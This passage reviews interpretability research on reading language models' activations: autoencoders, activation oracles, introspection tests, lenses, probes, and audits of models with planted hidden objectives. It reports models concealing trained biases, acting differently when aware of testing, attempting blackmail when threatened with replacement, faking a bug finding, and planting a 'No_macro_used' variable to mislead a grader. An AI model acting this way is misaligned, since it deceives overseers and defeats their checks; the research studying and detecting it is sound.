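A description can be false in its ordinary meaning and still help the reconstructor. Suppose the verbalizer often writes "beagle" when the text is about some other dog. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it can learn to treat "beagle" as "some kind of dog". Naming the wrong breed then lowers the score only slightly, and the description still scores better than one that doesn't mention a dog.

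### False details and true themes

NLA descriptions contain many false details, which researchers call confabulations. The description of one text about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the input. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, such as supposed quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, as we would expect if training penalizes a wrong detail only slightly.

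This is an error of granularity as well as of fact. "Korean historical records" would have been correct, but the description used a narrower term that did not apply. Automatic feature labels are often too broad instead. The warm start may partly explain the narrow terms. Claude wrote the summaries with the text in view, under instructions to be specific and include examples from it. The verbalizer learned the same style but has only the activation, which may not determine the details.

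Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were more likely to be true. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim. Reading for themes also loses detail. Someone who replaces "beagle" with "dog" will be right more often but can no longer tell which breed the model represents, even when it does represent one. The advice is also based on claims about the input, which anyone can check, and claims about the model's reasoning could be false at a different rate.

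In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use several extensions to the method to reduce the number of false claims. They also find that scores on all their tests improve early in training, but that long training can make descriptions worse on some of them. A better reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee a more useful description.

Some descriptions do capture what the model goes on to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When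 they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

### Information that may resist words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information in an activation may be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model cannot express it in language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior. A model may be unable to state its trigger even though other methods can detect it. The researchers don't know how common such information is, and they have not seen it limit their own audits. But an auditor who relies on descriptions may never find out what they omitted.

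NLAs leave 20 to 40% of variance unexplained, but this figure does not estimate how much information can't be put into words. Some of the unexplained variance may be noise, and some may be detail that a longer description or a better verbalizer could express. A feature that has no word, such as a high-low frequency detector, may still be describable in words. AlphaZero's chess concepts may come closer to being impossible to verbalize.

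### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a user's question about an activation, whereas a verbalizer describes an activation without being given a question. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes how to train an oracle from a copy of the model under study. The researchers add activations to the copy's internal state at placeholder tokens in its prompt. They train the copy to answer questions about the instructions the original model had received, to classify texts, and to predict the words before or after the token that an activation came from.

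The wording of the question can change the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built oracles, starting from their verbalizers, and found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on the language model Qwen often answer "No" regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right half the time, no better than guessing. But when the researchers compared the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No", it ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) deals with a related bias by asking whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment" and then repeating the question with the options reversed.

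The question also determines how specific the answer is. If someone asks whether a text is about a dog, "yes" is correct for a terrier, and the oracle need not mention the breed. Anthropic warns that an oracle may also make inferences that the model did not. A model might represent several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and the oracle could make that inference itself and name a category that the model had not formed.

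Open questions often produce vague answers. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), asked an activation oracle about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and 49.4% of the answers were vague or generic. Bauer and colleagues blame this partly on the training questions, many of which are about information the activations may not contain. They wrote new questions about the model's later reasoning. The answers became more specific, but hallucinations initially rose too, because specific claims are easier to get wrong.

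Asking repeatedly can filter out many of the errors. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a hidden word, 46.6% of its answers were correct. They then took ten answers for each case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

An oracle can also learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to give clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without stating it, then compared how often three oracles recovered the word. The table shows their clearest case.

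| Activations the oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's | 94% | 99% |
| Those of a model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Those of a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle with the most relevant training did worst. A simple classifier could still recover the word from the oracle's internal state, so the failure came from how the oracle turned that state into an answer. Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training example and so didn't help answer the training questions. Whatever the cause, an everyday word can be missing from a description even though the activation contains it.

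### Descriptions of the input rather than the model

An accurate description may still add nothing to what a reader could learn from the prompt. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods for this problem. One inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, and the other trains the copy to answer questions about activations. The tests asked for facts such as a country's currency. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations. For Llama 3.1, the trained method and the baseline both averaged 64%, while the untrained method averaged 38%. For a second model, the baseline scored higher than both methods.

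Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations. Answering from the rebuilt text worked about as well as the trained method on most of the tests. Good scores on such tests can therefore come from recovering the input and then using the verbalizer's own knowledge.

To separate the two models' knowledge, they taught the target model invented facts about invented people. A verbalizer that had not learned these facts got none of them right. In another version, only the verbalizer knew the facts, so a faithful description of the target should have scored no better than guessing. The trained method averaged 27%, compared with 24% when both models knew the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain part of either score, but whether the target knew the facts made no visible difference.

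Broader training may help. In the conference version of *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the input. For NLAs, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that the publicly released ones largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer, though performance fell by an amount equal to 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Much of what the descriptions convey is therefore not specific to one model.

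### Text inversion and hidden words

Jakkli and colleagues call the general problem text inversion. About 600,000 of an oracle's roughly one million training examples involve predicting nearby words. If the words before an activation mention modular arithmetic, the oracle can recover them and answer that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, without detecting any uncertainty.

They tested this with phrases such as "That means we only need to", which occurred both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary number. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing information. We don't know whether the activations at those phrases contained the difference, which makes the result harder to interpret. In another test, the researchers changed an earlier step in the model's reasoning so that the model changed its mind at the same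 words but for a different reason. The oracle updated its answer correctly only when it repeated a keyword from just before those words.

Hidden-word experiments provide the best answer to this objection. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) made twelve fine-tuned versions of four models, each trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever stating it. They then applied verbalizers trained only on the original models. The verbalizers' descriptions stated the secret word at 14 to 27% of token positions.

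Some of those positions come after the model has started giving hints, so a verbalizer could guess the word from them. But the user's message and the formatting around it contain none of the secret words and are identical for all three versions of a model, so recovering that text wouldn't reveal which word is right. At these positions, the descriptions named the right secret word 12 to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time.

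In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested verbalizers, models that describe activations in words, on activations that no text had produced. They combined the activations for three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the description named the expected fourth word, here "queen". It did so in 80 to 87% of cases, depending on the model, and almost never named the subtracted word, so the verbalizers were responding to directions in the activation. However, 45 to 78% of the descriptions also contained the added word, here "woman", which makes them less precise than the first figures suggest.

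Both experiments concern common words, so they show that a description can convey more than the input, but not whether it would for a concept without a name. Even for "moon", "ship" and "snow", at least 73% of the descriptions did not contain the secret word.

### Models' reports about their own states

The simplest way to get a description is to ask the model itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; experiments first published in 2025) tested whether such reports depend on the model's internal state. Lindsey recorded a model's activation when it was asked about a word, subtracted its average activation for other words, and added the result to the model's activations in a new conversation. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

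A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Even successful reports can be imprecise. When Lindsey injected a direction derived from text in capital letters, the model described something related to loudness or shouting. For "secrecy", it suggested concealment, hiddenness or privacy. A reader would get the general idea but not the original word. It is unclear how exact the report should be, since a direction derived from capital letters may well represent shouting too.

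Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Both models often detected an injection without identifying the concept. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". These errors differ from the false details in NLA descriptions, which usually relate to the right theme. If the injected concept was "justice", for example, replacing "apple" with a broader word would not make the answer correct.

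Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect only that something unusual has happened. A model may then name the right concept simply because the injection makes it more likely to write that word. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, models identified the concept correctly much less often.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity to content in a smaller Qwen model. When they injected one of nine concepts, the model's responses gave 1.05 bits of information about which one it was. If the nine were equally likely, full identification would take log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the remaining uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about four concepts. Lederman and Mahowald object that this measure also doesn't clearly separate recognizing a concept from being more likely to name it. The result also depended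 heavily on the prompt. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives.

Whether models have an advantage in describing themselves is unsettled. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got better results by training models for the task. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to produce the existing labels for SAE latents from the same model, given the latents' directions. On new latents, the copies' descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels, while Qwen3-8B scored 70 after the same training.

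Llama-3-8B, a close relative, matched the model's own score of 77. A much larger Llama model scored 64, or 74 after the researchers trained a map to align its activations with the target model's. Much of the advantage may therefore come from similar activations rather than from any special access a model has to itself. The training also reproduces the labels' faults. If the label for a terrier latent is "dog", the model learns to write "dog", and the judge marks that as correct.

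### Tests for descriptions that are true but too coarse

Checking a description against the input text cannot show that the description is too coarse, because "dog" is true of every text about terriers. Bauer and colleagues score vagueness separately from hallucination, which at least prevents an oracle from doing well by avoiding specific claims. But a judge who knows only the text can't tell how much detail the activation contains, and so can't tell whether a vague description leaves out detail or accurately describes a vague state.

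This problem is smaller when researchers know what the model represents. Bersia and Gaintseva trained models to hide a particular word, and scored exact answers separately from close associates. For the oracle that had trained on a model hiding the same word, counting close associates as correct raised the score by 16 percentage points.

Researchers could also compare similar states. In the experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, a description as broad as "weather" would have been enough to separate "snow" from "moon" and "ship". If the models hid "snow", "hail" and "frost" instead, the descriptions would need to be finer. McCann's proposed test for feature labels works in the same way.

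Researchers can also test this more directly with an NLA by editing a description and measuring the reconstruction again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims, but someone could replace "dog" with "terrier". If this brought the reconstruction closer to the activation, and replacing "dog" with "hound" did not, the original word was probably too broad. The test would have to cover many activations, since the effect of a single claim is noisy. It would also fail if the reconstructor had learned to ignore breeds because the verbalizer often gets them wrong.

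Interventions can reveal missing detail without a reconstructor. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict what happens when an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces one from "Paris is the capital of". If the output changes to "Italy", the prediction "another country" is true but does not match the answer. This test catches a coarse description only when the missing detail changes the output, so it can miss distinctions that the model represents.

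## Audits that rely on worded readings of a model

In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand which category a reading should name. Researchers can still test how much readings help by planting a problem in a model and giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the problem is. In one such test, the auditor's tools produced readings of the same hidden objective at different levels of generality, and the more specific readings failed to identify the objective.

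### A model trained to exploit reward models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained for audit experiments. Marks and colleagues first trained the variant on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, so the language model learns to write whatever scores well. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Marks and colleagues then taught the variant to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

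The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had no information about the original study. It could question the model and, depending on the condition, use an SAE, an NLA or a search of the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the SAE and the NLA on general text without the invented documents. The agent had to report the root cause of the model's behaviour and as many of the biases as it could find.

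Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report succeeded if it established that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study or by finding an internal state that represented the model's behaviour as an example of such a bias. A list of individual biases was not enough, however long. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader's scores matched theirs. They had also added a clause giving more credit for evidence from internal states, which probably helped the agents with an NLA. The clause would also have helped the agents with an SAE if the SAE had contained a suitable latent.

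Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause without any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any condition. Its latents pointed to individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea that connected them.

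The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the first-stage data, because they found the invented documents almost at once by searching for "reward model". Agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, so they did worse than agents with only the first-stage data.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model with the same planted objective. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a model without the objective.

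| Method | What the readings named |
|---|---|
| SAE | Individual biases |
| NLA just before the middle layer | Reward-model biases in general, and sometimes the Oxford study |
| NLA two-thirds of the way through the model | Individual biases |
| J-lens | "Reward" and "bias", as separate words |
| Logit lens | Neither word |

### The cost of readings that are too narrow

Even if the chocolate latent matched its label perfectly, it was narrower than what the auditor needed to know. Suppose an auditor finds ten of the 47 biases and the developer trains them away. The model keeps the other 37, and it may still exploit any new bias it learns about. Someone who knows only about the chocolate also has no reason to expect bad medical advice.

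Knowing the general idea behind a model's biases does not replace knowing the specific biases. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a bias they had already noticed to the idea behind it, and did not significantly increase the number of biases they found.

The SAE's failure doesn't show that the model lacked the general idea. In earlier work by Bricken and others, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained without them. This fits the finding that a concept must be common enough in an SAE's training data to get its own latent. An auditor of a new model can't add the right documents without already knowing what the problem is.

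The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained some information about the fictitious paper. The NLA may have succeeded because the verbalizer detected chocolate in an activation and supplied the connection itself. Two results count against this. The J-lens has no verbalizer, and it still listed "reward" and "bias". The later-layer NLA, which presumably started from the same weights, mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so the information already in the verbalizer was not enough.

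The layer's effect on the reading is a problem for any auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because previous research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model might choose the later layer, see chocolate in the readings and conclude that the model only has an unusual food preference.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions and SAE latents mostly agreed on ordinary text, but that claims in the descriptions were often more specific than the latents. Because the descriptions are not always broader, auditors can't correct for a method's usual level of detail by always looking for something broader or narrower.

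### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves well only then, it will look safer than it is. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic measured an unexpected drop to 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment and had to find out whether evaluation awareness was the reason.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always appear in a model's output, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. For each transcript, they produced NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of the descriptions.

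On 10 of the 16 tests, the method counted more than 5% of transcripts as aware. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary sessions (4%) with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With so few sessions, the true rate in ordinary use could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%, so a test result just above 5% may be no higher than the rate in ordinary use.

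Both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so "evaluation" correctly described the subject without showing that the model thought someone was testing it. The tests have a similar problem. The grader counted "GPQA-style question" as awareness, because GPQA is a well-known set of science questions for testing models, but did not count "Indian chemistry exam format". A model could recognise the style of GPQA without concluding that it was taking a test. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, but this doesn't show that they drew the line in the right place.

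In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. The model openly stated that it was aware of being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a response has 5,000 tokens and only 50 of them discuss the test, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 40% chance of including any of them. But the NLA's descriptions at tokens right next to the model's remarks did not express awareness either, so a larger sample might not have helped.

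The measure does respond to changes that should affect evaluation awareness. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, although several differences were within the noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use it to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

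NLA readings have also revealed more specific reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" to its script and set it to true. The NLA readings described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. A label such as "evaluation awareness" would have left out this apparent attempt to deceive, which is the most worrying part.

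### "Fake" in four audits

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on a similar blackmail scenario with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the model wrote anything, the readout included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". To test whether recognising the scenario as fictional affected the model's behaviour, they removed the word vectors for 28 tokens, including "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation".

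The share of responses in which the model said that the scenario was a test then fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses (7%), compared with none before. It still refused most of the time, on ethical grounds. The researchers needed 28 tokens because no single token covers evaluation awareness. Some of these tokens, such as "experiment", also have other uses, so removing them may have removed more than the recognition of a test.

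The word "fake" appeared in several of the other audits too, with different meanings.

| Situation | Words in the readout | What was fake |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 reads the blackmail scenario | fake, fictional | The scenario |
| Opus 4.5 reads search results that an auditor invented | fake, fraud, injection | The search results |
| Opus 4.6 fails to find a software bug and decides to invent one | fake, panic | The model's own finding |
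| Opus 4.6 passes off another agent's approval as a human's | fake, fraud | The model's own message |

In the first two cases, the model had detected an attempt to mislead it, while in the last two it was misleading others. An alarm triggered by "fake" or "fraud" would go off in all four, although an overseer would want to praise the model in the second case and stop it in the fourth.

Context can also put a suspicious word in the readout before the model has done anything wrong. In another case, where Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its answer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

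Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "trick" and "secretly" were common in its readout and nearly absent from that of a comparison model. But they were already common in the readout of an earlier version that had been trained on documents about cheating and had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The words may therefore reflect the documents the model was trained on as well as its tendency to cheat. They didn't appear on requests unrelated to coding, so an auditor who checked only ordinary conversation would have missed them.

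### Readings in current practice

Developers now use readings of a model's internal states in routine safety work. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards problems that affect safety now or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The team also investigates incidents, often to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

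Recent system cards, which developers publish to report a new model's test results, include conclusions from worded readings. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

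Readings score 6 only if they connect the awareness to something the model chose to do; otherwise they score at most 5. This category is narrower than the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, which included any reference to a test, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable, although both are called "evaluation awareness". cheema also objects that the system card barely estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

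Behavioural experiments can help answer that. In a tentative test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This measures the effect of telling a model that it is being tested, which may differ from the effect of the model suspecting it on its own.

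Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which discards groups of activations that make the J-lens noisy and filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens does. An overseer with a cleaner list of tokens would still have to work out what "fake" refers to.

### What an overseer can infer from a word

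Suppose an overseer treats the word "deception" in a reading as an alarm. Let r be the alarm's recall, the share of deceptive transcripts it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of honest transcripts it flags. By Bayes' rule,

odds of deception after an alarm = earlier odds × r / f

odds of deception after no alarm = earlier odds × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

Now take 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive, and three possible alarms. The first comes from a feature for lies about test results. The second comes from one for anything to do with falsehood, including novels and news about fraud. The third comes from one for secrecy, which covers some lies but also passwords and surprise parties. (The numbers are invented.)

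| Feature behind the alarm | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged | Chance of deception after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower than "deception" | 20 of 100 | 10 of 9,900 | 67% | 0.8% |
| Broader | 95 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 9% | 0.06% |
| Cross-cutting | 20 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 2% | 0.9% |

Before any reading, the chance of deception is 1%. If the narrow feature doesn't fire, that chance falls only to 0.8%, so the overseer has learned almost nothing. The broad feature is reassuring when it doesn't fire, but about ten of every eleven of its alarms are false. The cross-cutting feature is of little use whether or not it fires. All three could be labeled "deception", and the overseer would need r and f to tell them apart.

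An alarm is even weaker evidence when deception is rarer. If only one transcript in 10,000 were deceptive, the chance that a transcript flagged by the narrow feature was deceptive would fall from 67% to about 2%.

Taking more readings may not help much. A feature for lies about test results will miss a lie about a customer's refund however many tokens the overseer checks. Feature absorption causes the same kind of repeated miss. If each reading instead had an independent 20% chance of catching a lie, ten readings would catch 89% of lies.

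Several narrow features can together cover a broad category, as the 28 tokens did for evaluation awareness. But the overseer has to know which features to include, and a missing one leaves a gap. Combining methods helps only if they have different gaps. According to Anthropic, models are less able to report what lies outside the J-space, so asking the model could easily miss the same things as the J-lens.

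### Probes trained on examples

A probe learns from examples with and without some property, so researchers could train one for a property that has no suitable word, as long as they could sort the examples. The simplest version needs only two prompts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers took the activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested and subtracted those on a matching control prompt. They used the resulting direction for steering, but its strength in a new activation could also serve as a reading.

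Probes did better than the best-matching latents in the first-letter experiments, and they take much less compute to run than NLAs. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think probes have less capacity to produce made-up information, because each performs only a simple calculation, though they could miss information that a model stores nonlinearly.

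What a probe detects depends on how its training examples were labelled, and "deception" has no exact boundary, unlike "starts with S". If the people labelling the examples leave out statements that are true but misleading, the probe may learn to ignore them. The choice of honest examples matters just as much. If they are all plain factual answers, a probe could separate them from lies by detecting anything made up. It would then flag fiction as deceptive, yet still have excellent accuracy on examples similar to its training data.

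Somebody therefore has to decide what the word covers before testing any of these tools. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an assistant to turn an overseer's question into a testable criterion and then produce data that meets it. This would at least let people see where the boundary was drawn and disagree about it.

Someone also has to think of a question before they can build a probe for it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, but nobody had a reason to build a probe for "the user's first language is really Russian". NLA descriptions mentioned this idea long before the model switched languages.

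### Readings as leads

The Russian case is also the best reply to the worries about false alarms, because it shows that an inaccurate reading can still be useful if an auditor can check it some other way. "Russian" was an imprecise description of the model's state, but it was enough to guide the researchers' search. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and found the same pattern in all of them. This led them to suspect, and then find, faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

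The researchers handled a wrong tool result in the same way. Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer to a sum, 491, although the tool had returned 492, and did not mention the difference. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They then traced how SAE latents influenced the answer and found that the model had computed 491 before using the tool and relied mostly on that result.

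Readings that are too narrow can miss a problem, which leaves the auditor with no lead to check. The reply therefore works only for readings that are too broad, where the auditor loses some time on false leads. It also assumes that someone has time to follow the leads, which is realistic for an audit of a few hundred transcripts but not for a monitor that reads millions.

Neel Nanda believes interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one of several layers of defence, according to a course page from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT. How far auditors can rely on interpretability depends on how often it misses things, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Researchers could measure these limits by planting a single bias in one model, a family of related biases in another and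 a general motive in a third, then recording which tools identify the problem at the level of generality an auditor would need.
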